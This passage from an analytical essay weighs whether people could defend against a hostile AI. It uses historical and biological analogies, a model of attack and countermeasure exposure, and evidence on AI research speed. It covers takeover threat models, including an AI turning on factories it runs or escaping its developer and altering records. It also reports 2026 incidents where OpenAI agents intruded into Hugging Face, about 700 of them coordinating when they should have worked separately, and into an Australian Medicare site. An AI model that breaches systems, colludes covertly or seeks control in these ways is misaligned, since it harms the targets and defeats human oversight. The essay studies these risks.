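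Guerrilla war also depends on a restrained enemy. Guerrillas need somewhere to hide and a friendly population, and they have to leave their farms and families where the enemy can reach them. In 1900 the Boer commanders in South Africa were closely divided over whether to surrender, and their faith in British civility tipped them towards guerrilla war. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British concentration camps, and the Boers lost. In the Caucasus, Russian troops couldn't catch Chechen fighters in the beech forests, so they cut down the forests. Arreguín-Toft notes that when the attacker wants to destroy a people, guerrilla defence can lead to losses too great to bear.

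### Bacteria against chemists

Bacteria are far less intelligent than the chemists who design antibiotics, but they have kept up for eighty years because there are so many of them. If one bacterium in 100 million happens to carry a mutation that protects it from a new drug, an infection with 10 billion bacteria contains about 100 resistant ones before the patient takes the first pill. The drug kills the rest, and the survivors multiply. Many bacteria can divide in under an hour, and they can pass resistance genes to each other, even between species.

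Doctors began using methicillin around 1960 against staphylococci that had become resistant to penicillin. British microbiologists reported staphylococci resistant to methicillin about a year later, in 1961, but the resistance may be older than the drug. In 2017 Catriona Harkins and colleagues traced the family tree of these bacteria and concluded that resistance to methicillin had appeared in the 1940s.

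Chemists and doctors can counter resistance effectively by using several drugs at once. If resistance to each of two drugs arises independently in one bacterium in 100 million, only one in 10¹⁶ resists both, and an infection of 10 billion bacteria has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing one. Doctors have treated tuberculosis this way since around 1950. Resistance still spreads, partly because patients stop treatment early and partly because drug companies earn little from new antibiotics and so develop few.

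Bacteria also have an advantage because the drug mustn't kill the patient. Bleach, fire and pressurised steam kill bacteria reliably, and eighty years of evolution have hardly changed that. Bacteria keep pace with chemists who are limited to drugs that patients can survive. An AI that didn't care about life on Earth would have more weapons to choose from.

### Rabbits and the myxoma virus

In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control perhaps 600 million rabbits. It killed about 99.8 per cent of the rabbits it infected. At that rate, more than a million would have survived even if the virus had reached every rabbit in the country.

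The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues then tracked how deadly the virus was by testing samples on laboratory rabbits. Within a few years, most samples killed between 70 and 95 per cent of them. The milder strains spread better because mosquitoes carry the virus, and a rabbit that lives for weeks gives them more chances to bite than one that dies in days. The rabbits also became more resistant. Fenner's group caught young wild rabbits between epidemics and infected them with a standard strain. It killed about 90 per cent of those caught early on, but only about a quarter of those caught after seven epidemics.

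The contest between the virus and Australia's rabbits continued, and the country still has a great many rabbits. Virus samples from the 1990s caused more severe disease in laboratory rabbits than those from the 1950s, probably because the virus had been evolving to overcome wild rabbits' new resistance.

The rabbits were lucky that their enemy was a virus, because natural selection favors viruses that spread well, and a virus that kills its hosts too fast spreads poorly. A planner who wanted the rabbits dead would have noticed the virus growing milder and released something else. Australian scientists tried this in the 1990s with a second virus, which killed huge numbers of rabbits but again not all.

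### What people have wiped out

Vaccination ended the natural spread of smallpox in 1977 and had eradicated the cattle disease rinderpest by 2011. Smallpox was an unusually easy target. It infected only humans, nearly everyone who caught it had an obvious rash, and the virus changed slowly enough for one vaccine to keep working. Health workers could therefore find each outbreak and vaccinate everyone around it. A sufficiently organised opponent can beat an enemy that cannot hide and adapts slowly, even after thousands of years of failure.

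People defeated the screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living cattle, by releasing sterile males. The entomologist Edward Knipling realised that because the females usually mate only once, a female that mates with a sterile male leaves no offspring. If people release the same number of sterile males in each generation, each release works better than the last because fewer wild males remain to compete with them. Suppose an area has a million wild males, and people release nine million sterile ones per generation. If the population would otherwise stay level, only a tenth of matings are fertile, and the next generation has 100,000 wild males. Sterile males now outnumber them 90 to 1, so the generation after that has about 1,100, and the one after that has none.

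With this method, the United States and its neighbours cleared the screwworm from everywhere north of Panama by the early 2000s. It has spread north again since 2023, after the barrier of sterile flies failed. The campaign is still the nearest thing in nature to an attack that the weaker side cannot understand. Over several decades, the flies never evolved a general defence against it. Resistance to a poison can evolve much more easily than the ability to detect radiation damage in a mate.

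Large numbers don't guarantee survival. North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the early nineteenth century, and the last one died in a zoo in 1914. Nobody had set out to exterminate them. They nested in enormous colonies, which hunters could learn about by telegraph and reach by rail, and each pair usually raised only one chick a year.

### What people would have against an AI

Copying helped the Mapuche and the Ethiopians because they could use a horse or a rifle without knowing how to produce one. Captured robots might be useful in the same way, but only if the AI hadn't locked them or built them to report their position. Ethiopia's emperor, Menelik II, could also buy weapons from several European powers. People fighting an AI would need another source of advanced technology, and the only likely one is another AI. They would also need time, because the Mapuche took decades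 to build up their cavalry and an AI might produce its next generation of weapons in months.

Large numbers help bacteria adapt because natural selection acts on them over many generations. Bacteria that divide once an hour go through about 220,000 generations in 25 years, roughly the length of one human generation. The world's eight billion or so people would have to adapt through ideas instead. Ideas can spread in a day, and billions of people trying different things might find a defence that no planner would have thought of. But an AI can try many things at once too. If it can run hundreds of thousands of copies that share what they learn, it can combine the rapid trial and error of bacteria with the understanding of the chemists who develop antibiotics.

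Dispersal is a human strength. People live on every continent and on thousands of islands, and like the Mapuche they have no single leader whose capture would end the war. But as with the emus, dispersal would help them survive more than it would help them stay in control. More than half of all people live in towns and cities and depend on food, power and medicine from elsewhere. Even the Mapuche had to break off a siege in 1564, partly because the harvest was due.

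The rival's limited resolve may have saved more weak sides than anything else, but it is the hardest advantage to count on against an AI, which has no voters who could tire of the war and no conscripts who could mutiny. In the wars Arreguín-Toft studied, delay hurt the strong side, but an AI that spent the time building factories would benefit. An AI that had taken over might still let the last humans survive because hunting them down wasn't worth the trouble, just as empires often left deserts and mountains to the people who already lived there.

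## Whether defences could be built in time

People facing a hostile AI would probably not have the decades that the Mapuche took to answer Spanish cavalry. The arithmetic of the countermeasure loop gave the average number of attacks open at any moment. A slightly fuller model also gives the chance that at least one is open, and separates the time defenders spend inventing countermeasures from the time they spend deploying them. Its numbers are illustrative, not forecasts.

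### A model of exposure

Suppose new attacks appear at an average rate of r per day and each stays open for T days on average. (T here is the closing time, not the gap between attacks.) The average number open is then rT, as before. If the attacks arrive independently and the defenders can work on all of them at once, the chance that at least one is open is

1 − e^(−rT).

With one new attack every 60 days and a closing time of 30 days, rT is 0.5 and the chance is 39 per cent. If the attacker becomes ten times as productive and the closing time stays the same, rT rises to 5 and the chance to 99 per cent.

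The defenders might also invent faster. Suppose they spend 20 of their 30 days inventing the answer and 10 deploying it (including manufacture). If both sides now invent ten times faster, the defenders' invention takes two days but deployment still takes 10, so the closing time falls to 12 days. A new attack now arrives every six days, so rT is 2 and the chance is 86 per cent. The defenders are much worse off than when they started, even though their invention has sped up as much as the attacker's.

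| Case | Days between attacks | Closing time in days | Average number open | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 30 | 0.5 | 39% |
| Only the attacker speeds up | 6 | 30 | 5 | 99% |
| Both sides invent ten times faster | 6 | 12 | 2 | 86% |
| The defenders invent instantly | 6 | 10 | 1.7 | 81% |
| The defenders also deploy ten times faster | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 39% |

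The trouble is the ten days of deployment. If both sides invent s times faster, the average number of open attacks is

(s/60) × (20/s + 10) = 1/3 + s/6.

In the first term, the two sides' gains in speed cancel out. The second term keeps growing because each countermeasure still takes ten days to reach people. At a hundredfold speed-up, an average of 17 attacks are without a deployed countermeasure at any time. So an AI ally that invented countermeasures as fast as the attacker invented attacks would not be enough unless people could also deploy them faster.

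This assumes that the attacker spends all its time inventing. Suppose it spends 40 of its 60 days inventing and 20 building and testing. A tenfold speed-up in invention then gives one attack every 24 days. The defenders close each in 12, so the chance of an open attack is back to 39 per cent. Even if both sides invented instantly, the attacker would need 20 days per attack and the defenders 10 per answer, and the chance would be the same. Once invention takes almost no time, the contest depends on how long the defenders take to deploy compared with how long the attacker takes to build.

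However, the attacker could build several weapons at once. With ten times as many workshops, it could run ten projects side by side and release an attack every 2.4 days, even though each took 24 days to build, and the chance would again be 99 per cent. Slow building therefore delays the first attack, and the number of workshops limits how fast the others follow.

The weakest assumption is probably that attacks arrive independently, since a good planner would choose when to attack. An attacker could hold back ten attacks and release them together every 600 days. With a closing time of 30 days, people would be exposed only 5 per cent of the time, but to ten attacks at once. That looks better by the formula's measure, but it could easily be more dangerous than facing the attacks separately.

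### Closing times in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine gives the best recent evidence of how quickly people can counter a new attack when their lives depend on it. *Innovation Under Fire* (Phachulia, 2026) reports that development cycles that would normally take years have shrunk to weeks or even days. Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the research organisation CNA, puts the cycle of new drones and new defences at two weeks to three months, according to the think tank CEPA. The war correspondent David Kirichenko told CEPA that a few months was typical. Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025), a less solid source than the research institutes, estimates that Russia lags Ukrainian innovations by three to six months.

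If these figures are roughly closing times, the model gives very different levels of exposure. With a new attack every 60 days, at least one attack is open 21 per cent of the time if closing takes two weeks, 78 per cent if it takes three months, and 95 per cent if it takes six months.

Early in the war in Ukraine, each side adapted quickly to the other's drones and jammers. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, traces the sequence from spring 2022, when Ukrainian soldiers used commercial drones to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 kilometres away. The Russians brought up jammers on trucks. By autumn the Ukrainians had added signal amplifiers, remote antennas and second batteries, and could fly slightly further. During 2023 jammers shrank from truckloads of several tonnes to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms that a soldier could carry.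 Kostiuk and colleagues count eight phases of drone development in four years, or about one every six months.

Most of those answers were modest changes to equipment that both sides understood. A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable was a bigger change. The drone unwinds the cable behind it as it flies, and the cable carries commands and video, so there is no radio signal to jam or detect. It is heavier, slower and harder to fly than an ordinary drone, but it can follow a trench or enter a building without losing contact.

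Russia began mass-producing jam-proof drones in November 2024. Its drone unit Rubicon then used them in the Kursk region, where Ukrainian troops held a strip of Russian territory. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*, the drones damaged or destroyed hundreds of trucks and other vehicles in a few weeks, and the Ukrainians, short of supplies, retreated. NATO made the drones the theme of its 2025 Innovation Challenge, but the Atlantic Council sees no single defence against them. In February 2026, fifteen months after mass production began, *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* (Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen, 2026) still described them as immune to jamming.

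Soldiers have adapted by shooting the drones down with shotguns, hanging nets, digging in and attacking the crews before they launch. Both armies keep most of their tanks further back and use them as artillery, and Ukraine sends supplies forward on ground robots that cost about $20,000 each. Within months, Ukraine had defences that let its troops go on fighting, but they still can't drive a truck to the front as safely as before. How long it takes to close the attack therefore depends on what counts as closed, as it did with the jamming of X-Gerät.

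The history of this drone also weakens the claim that the better inventor wins every round. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, Ukrainians were experimenting with fibre-optic control from 2022 but struggled to mass-produce it, and the Russians saw the idea and manufactured it. The Atlantic Council describes the drones as a Russian experiment at first, so the credit is in dispute. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* likewise finds that Russia generally seems slower to innovate but deploys ideas in volume once they have proved effective.

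Ukraine learned to manufacture drones in large numbers. The Australian Army Research Centre counts seven Ukrainian companies making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and more than 500 making 4.5 million in 2025. On average, output doubled about every four months. But it was already above two million in 2024, so the last doubling took about a year. By then money had become a limit, because the government could afford only about a third of what the country's arms industry could produce. Kostiuk and colleagues add that training cycles cannot be shortened, which they call the biggest lesson Ukraine has drawn from the war.

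Some attacks still succeed even though they are well understood. CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* reports that Ukraine often intercepts more than 85 per cent of Russia's long-range Shahed drones, but has stopped only 10.2 per cent of ballistic missiles in 2026. Ballistic missiles were invented in the 1940s, and systems that can shoot them down exist. Ukraine doesn't have enough of these systems, while Russia increased the number of missiles it fired by more than 700 per cent between 2023 and 2025. An AI adviser could not fix this shortage by explaining how interceptors work.

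All these times are for humans fighting humans with similar technology. They are probably close to the best people can do without much help from AI, since few defenders will be more motivated or get faster feedback from the front.

### How fast AI research could go

The speed-up in the model was tenfold. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who study the long-term effects of AI, expect one of about that size. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they forecast that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

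The world's human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The cost of running an AI of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, and the hardware available for running AIs grows about 2.5-fold, so companies could run about 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before. If AI and human researchers contributed equally in one year, total research effort would be about 13 times as large a year later.

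Discoveries get harder to make, so more effort doesn't bring proportionally more progress. According to an estimate quoted in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), keeping computer chips improving steadily takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, doubt that this would hold AI back for long. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient programs, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could multiply its artificial researchers by 18 in little more than a year at the same cost.

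Both forecasts begin with AI that can do a researcher's job. The most widely used measure of progress towards that is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of computer tasks, and an AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute later put the doubling time at a little over four months, using an 80 per cent success rate.

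The horizon is a poor guide to who would win a contest of inventions, for reasons the philosopher Toby Ord gives in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). METR's tasks take people 16 hours at most, so METR cannot reliably measure longer horizons. The horizon measures how long a task an AI can finish without failing, not how fast or original its work is. Even an infinite horizon would mean only perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test. A system could reach that and still lack the creativity to design a weapon or a defence against one.

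Ord mainly examines whether AI that improves AI could produce infinite progress in a finite time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined in 1985 that AI researchers would double computing speed in two years, and that the faster machines would then need one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Ord shows that this can happen only if the time for each round of improvement, which he calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the generation time has any minimum, progress can be enormously fast but never infinite. With a minimum of three months, for example, computing speed in Solomonoff's scenario would eventually grow 16-fold every year.

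Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum. An AI might redesign the software around itself in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's chips could take decades. He doesn't find this reassuring, because even a plain tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. With a tenfold speed-up, the model's defenders were exposed 86 per cent of the time.

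None of this seems to have happened yet. The AI company Anthropic reported in a September 2026 system card that it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace. The company was judging its own work, and even a 50 per cent speed-up would not have counted. Still, Anthropic has better access to powerful AI than almost anyone, so if AI had made research ten times faster, it should have been obvious there.

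### What thinking can't hurry

In his 2008 essay "Thinkism", Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, used the title word for the mistake of expecting intelligence alone to solve everything. He argued that nobody can cure ageing by reading every paper on it and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain the answer. Someone has to run experiments on cells and bodies, and biological processes take time. Even physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn little about new particles without a collider.

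Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, accepts much of this. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he suggests asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much extra intelligence helps when other things are in short supply. He says it can be held back by the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. Even so, he expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, because a clever enough researcher finds ways round most obstacles other than physical law. For example, some experiments that once needed live animals now work in a dish.

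Suppose a project takes 100 days, half of them spent thinking and half on five experiments of ten days each. Instant thinking saves only 50 days. If a better researcher also runs only the one experiment that answers the question, the project takes ten days, even though the experiment itself is no faster. Kelly is right that some waiting will always remain. How much of it can be avoided depends on how many unnecessary experiments human researchers run, and in an unfamiliar field they usually run a lot.

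Genewein and colleagues also mention that some experiments are hard to speed up. Chemical reactions and moving heavy objects take time, and nobody can simulate a new organism or the weather precisely over long periods. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect research to speed up unevenly, with mathematics and computer science advancing faster than drug development and particle physics. A weapon that depends on the slower sciences would also take longer to invent.

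### Who has to wait longer

Both sides have to build what they invent, but the same delay can cost them very different amounts.

Secrecy gives the attacker a head start. If it spends two years building a weapon in secret, the defenders can start work on a countermeasure only when they discover the weapon or the attacker uses it. They then have to invent, manufacture and deliver the countermeasure while the damage mounts. But factories and test sites are hard to hide. Testing the weapon could give people their first clue that it exists, but an untested weapon might fail.

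Defenders usually also have to cover more ground. An attacker needs only enough weapons for the places it chooses, but the defenders don't know which those will be and may have to protect every city. This can be ruinously expensive. According to Sweijs and colleagues, when Russian decoy drones entered Polish airspace in autumn 2025, defenders had to stop them with rockets costing $1.2 million each. Ukraine had the same problem early in the war, and took years to bring the costs of attack and defence much closer together with mobile gun crews and cheap interceptor drones.

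Human institutions add a delay that an AI might not have. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the history of the last century running ten times faster while people think at their usual speed. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Rules impose some of these delays. The American drug regulator has to announce a meeting of its outside advisers at least 15 days ahead, which is longer than the closing time in the model's faster case.

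People can suspend such rules in an emergency. Ukrainian brigades deal directly with engineers and factories, and good ideas spread between brigades. Sweijs and colleagues contrast this with western Europe, where small firms wait a long time for orders and struggle to enter the market. But Ukraine made these changes while under invasion, and an attack meant to be over within days would leave no time for that kind of reform.

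An AI that found robots too slow to build could start with hacking and persuasion, which don't require factories, so physical limits might change its plans more than delay them. Defenders have less choice about where to fight, although they can also patch software flaws without a factory.

An AI that began with few factories of its own would have to buy, borrow or steal what it needed, and people could try to cut off its supplies. Russia and Ukraine depend on Chinese chips, magnets, motors and batteries for their drones, and Chinese export restrictions have already shown how vulnerable this makes them. An AI's suppliers might have similar power over it if they knew they were selling to it.

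The defenders can do some of the slow work in advance too. Nets and earthworks were invented before anyone had thought of drones, yet they work against them. If general protection of this kind stopped half of all new attacks from the outset, the 86 per cent in the model would fall to 63. It would fall further if factories kept spare capacity and crews had already trained, because the ten days of deployment would also shrink. All of this has to be done before the first attack, when the spending looks wasteful.

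People's advantage in factories may not last. If companies put AI in charge of production, deployment would speed up for everyone while the AI was loyal. If it then turned on them, it could build quickly, and the defenders would have to get their nets and interceptors from factories it ran.

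## Whether people could detect and understand an unfamiliar attack

The model of exposure assumed that defenders noticed and understood an attack immediately, so they started inventing a countermeasure on the day it arrived. Real defenders might mistake an attack for an accident and invent nothing, or they might know that something was wrong but not what to build against it.

### The air conditioner

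The best-known example of an invention that people could not have foreseen is a peaceful one, the air conditioner. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, asks how people of the eleventh century might cool a house. They would understand a plan to bring in river water and run it over nearby surfaces. But if they saw a sketch of an air conditioner, with no demonstration or explanation, they wouldn't recognise it as a good answer.

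An air conditioner compresses a vapour, which heats it, and releases the heat outdoors. The fluid then passes through a narrow valve, where its pressure drops and it becomes cold enough to chill the room. Nobody in the eleventh century knew how pressure and temperature are related, so even if craftsmen had managed to build the machine exactly to plan, the cold air would have surprised them.

Defenders could read an attacker's whole plan and still not expect it to work, because it depends on facts they don't know. Yudkowsky calls this strong cognitive uncontainability. In the ordinary kind, the defenders' list of possible attacks is incomplete.

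An attack is more likely to baffle people in a field where human knowledge has large gaps. *Strong uncontainability*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of human psychology, where people have often been surprised by what works. The entry also points out that people of the tenth century could not have foreseen the technology of the twentieth, although both had the same kind of brain. It would be odd if ours were the first generation to have found all the laws of nature. But chemists know their field well enough to be sure that no mind, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

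### Foreseeing, noticing and understanding

The air conditioner example illustrates only a failure to predict. Once somebody switched it on, the householders would notice the cold air within minutes, and a patient teacher could explain where it came from. An attack could likewise surprise everybody and still be obvious as soon as it began. It could also go unnoticed for years, or people could notice it without understanding how it worked.

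AIDS shows how different these delays can be. Nobody foresaw it, and the virus had been spreading among people for decades before American doctors reported the first cases in June 1981. French researchers isolated the virus about two years later, in 1983, and doctors had highly effective combinations of drugs thirteen years after that, in 1996.

An attack that looks like ordinary misfortune is hard to notice because ordinary misfortune is so common. Suppose a country has 1,000 accidental power failures a year and an attacker adds ten. If investigators have a test that flags 95 per cent of the attacks but also 5 per cent of the accidents, they will flag about 60 failures, of which only nine or ten are attacks. About 84 per cent of the alarms will be false, and staff who spend all year investigating false alarms may start to ignore alarms altogether.

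But an attacker who hides in this way has to keep the damage small or slow, at least at first. Ten power failures hidden among a thousand aren't enough to conquer anyone. The dangerous case is an attack that spreads unnoticed and then does its damage all at once, like the biological weapons in *AI 2027*.

### Two intrusions in 2026

Two incidents with OpenAI's agents give some idea of how long people take to notice an AI's intrusion and trace it to its source. One is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked separately were in contact with each other, and that around 700 of them took part. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage.

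The other incident involved a single agent and a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails tabled in parliament. The agent got into the site on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs, but did not email the agency in charge until 10 September, and nobody there noticed the email until the following afternoon.

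| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| The target knew about it | By 16 July | 11 September |
| OpenAI traced it to its own agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Days from the start until the target knew | At most 5 | 84 |
| Days from the start until OpenAI traced it | 9 | At most 54 |
| Agents involved | About 700 | 1 |

The Australian agency learned of the breach only because OpenAI told it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed it (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

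If the defenders in the exposure model's starting case also needed 84 days to notice each attack, the chance that at least one attack was open would rise from 39 to 85 per cent.

Australia's defenders understood the breach much faster than they noticed it. Within four days of reading the email, the agency's security staff had confirmed the flaw. That is about as fast as one would expect for an attack on ordinary software, which security staff know well. The incident is therefore evidence about how well people notice attacks, but hardly any evidence about how they would cope with unfamiliar science.

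Both incidents probably make attribution look easier than it would be in a real contest. OpenAI had its agents' records and was willing to search them, while a hostile AI that had escaped its developer might leave no records, or altered ones. The Medicare delay, however, may exaggerate how hard an attack is to notice, because the site held only aggregated statistics and the agent did no obvious damage. People would search much harder for the cause if hospital equipment stopped working.

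### Deutsch's universal explainers

People might notice an attack immediately and still be unable to understand it. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues that this inability could not be permanent, because people are "universal explainers" who can understand anything that can be explained.

Deutsch compares minds to general-purpose computers, each of which can run any program that another can, given enough memory and time. He thinks a mind either can create explanations, by guessing and then criticising its guesses, or it can't. In his view, no higher kind of mind could create explanations that people are unable to understand. A superintelligence might have far more memory and speed than a person, but people could use technology to add to their own.

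Deutsch could accept everything in the air-conditioner example, because the early eleventh-century physician Avicenna lacked some physics that he could presumably have learned. But *Strong uncontainability* leaves open the possibility that a superintelligence's methods might be as inexplicable to people as an air conditioner is to a chimpanzee, even after people had seen them work, and Deutsch disagrees with that.

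The weak point in Deutsch's argument is the step from computing to understanding. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an essay on LessWrong, says its writer could have learned in kindergarten to carry out any logical operation by rote, with no idea what it was for. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper could likewise carry out a superintelligence's calculations without understanding them.

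History can't settle whether people could understand an unfamiliar attack, because they have never met a mind much more capable than their own, and textbooks would not contain an explanation that no human could follow. Still, physicists have come to understand quantum mechanics and curved space, which nothing in human evolution prepared them for, so it would be rash to assume that the limit of human understanding is close.

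### Understanding that comes too late

The more serious objection for defenders is about time. Interviewing Deutsch on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel doubted that people could expand their brains' memory and speed easily or without limit. He also mentioned that between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans had scored in the lowest band of a national literacy survey, where people struggle to find the expiry date on a driving licence. Nobody would plan a defence that depended on all of them learning quantum computing, even if they could in principle. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a critique on a personal website, similarly argues that two computers may be able to run the same programs in theory, but one may be too slow to be useful.

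In the earlier example of AI copies, each copy performed 10¹⁴ operations a second. A person using the pencil-and-paper method at one operation a second would need about three million years to follow one second of a copy's thinking.

In an interview for TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), Deutsch agreed that people process far less than a billion bits per second, but said that they don't work by going through all the options. A chess player looks at the board and tries to understand the situation. Engineers can understand how a gas behaves without following each molecule. This is a good answer to the three-million-year figure, but someone still has to find the right simplification while the attack continues.

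Understanding an attack quickly may not be enough either. Two days after the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, the Japanese physicist Yoshio Nishina flew there and confirmed what it was. He knew the principles because he had worked on nuclear weapons himself. The next day another bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki, and Japan had no defence against a third.

People sometimes solve a problem without understanding it. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave pairs of sailors with scurvy different remedies, and the two who ate oranges and lemons recovered quickly. Nobody identified vitamin C until around 1930, but by then lemon juice had been preventing scurvy in the Royal Navy for generations. Defenders could likewise try different countermeasures against an attack they didn't understand.

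In the 1860s the navy switched from lemons to West Indian limes, whose juice contained much less vitamin C. The mistake went unnoticed for a while because steamships were faster and sailors spent less time without fresh food, but scurvy returned on polar expeditions. People who don't know why a remedy works may not notice when it stops working, and a hostile AI could cause such a failure.

### Learning from better players

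Board games offer the clearest evidence that people can learn from a superior mind. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program compared the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice. If the program's choice gave a 55 per cent chance and the player's gave 52, the move had lowered the player's chance by three percentage points relative to the program's choice.

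Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these new moves were more often good. That suggests they did more than memorise a few of the programs' openings, although a player could copy a new move from a program without knowing why it works. University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* describes a separate study of nearly 750,000 moves, in which decisions also improved when players used strategies suggested by an AI.

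Learning from a superhuman program can make people much better players without making them good enough to beat it. In January 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, the top-ranked player at the time, a two-stone head start and still beat him.

The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside it for ideas that human players might not have. They searched its internal calculations for patterns that corresponded to particular ways of playing, and kept only those that seemed absent from human games and that another program could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters then solved positions unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions to such positions, and tried new ones.

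All four players did better after the lesson. If each player's score had been equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all four would have improved one time in sixteen, so the result is encouraging but not strong. There was no control group, so some of the gain might also have come from practice. More importantly, the researchers had selected ideas that were teachable. They showed that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but an attacker wouldn't be limited to teachable ones.

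The students in these studies also had very good conditions for learning. Go professionals can ask a program about any position as often as they like, and the grandmasters had researchers who prepared the lessons. Defenders would be trying to learn from an opponent that was trying to keep them confused. The closest case in Go is the expert who learned the winning trick against KataGo from game records, but he had as many records as he wanted.

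### Checking what nobody could find

Defenders don't always need to match the inventor, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The gap is even larger for long proofs. If a proof has 100 steps and each offers ten plausible choices, there are 10¹⁰⁰ routes to try, but a reader of the finished proof needs to check only those 100 steps.

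Software can do this checking. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics, the author spells out every step of a proof, and a fairly small program confirms that each follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The check doesn't depend on how the author thought of the proof or whether the author is honest. If the program works properly, even a hostile superintelligence can't make it accept a false theorem.

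OpenAI tried this at scale on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from a test on about 4,000 problems. The average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. About 42 per cent of the main results had machine-checked proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

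People have to check the rest, which is much slower. OpenAI had already acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers ten research problems it attempted in February, that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says reviewing a major result usually takes months or even years. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results lacked a machine-checked proof. At three months each, one team of experts would need 54 years to review them.

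People can check a proof perfectly without understanding it. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) treats confirming a proof and grasping the ideas behind it as separate stages of scientific work. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted agree that people still need time to understand the model's results. A checked result might be enough for a defender, since an engineer can rely on a theorem about a code without knowing why it is true.

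### Why a plan is harder to check

A checker can verify a proof from what is on the page, but whether a plan succeeds depends on what happens in the world, and nobody has a complete list of the world's rules to give the checker. An eleventh-century smith could have inspected every joint of an air conditioner against its drawing, found no mistake, and still not known what the machine did.

People also have to say exactly what they want to check. Mathematicians can do this for a theorem, but "this plan won't hurt anyone" is imprecise, and a mistake in the wording can make a valid proof useless. For example, a proof that only one key opens a lock doesn't stop a burglar who takes the door off its hinges. To know whether a plan is safe, defenders have to rule out every harmful effect, including effects that depend on science they don't have.

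They could test the plan instead, which would have worked well for the air conditioner. Tests are most useful when the effects are quick, visible and survivable. If a device did harm in 1 per cent of uses, 300 independent trials would have only about a 5 per cent chance of showing no harm, so a clean record would be fairly reassuring. But that calculation assumes the device behaves the same way after the trials, and a hostile designer could build one that did no harm until they were over.

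Defenders could refuse any plan they didn't fully understand. In the eleventh century, that would have limited people to cooling their houses with methods they understood, such as river water. The rule would protect defenders from many tricks, but it would also deny them the best inventions, which the attacker could still use.

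## Attack and defence in computer security

People already use AI for both attack and defence in computer security. Many attacks start with a flaw in a program, such as a missing check that lets an outsider run commands. Attackers write code that exploits the flaw, and defenders write a patch that removes it. Both must find the flaw before they can do this, so better AI helps both sides search for it. Buterin and Christiano disagree about which side will gain more.

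### A hundred flaws

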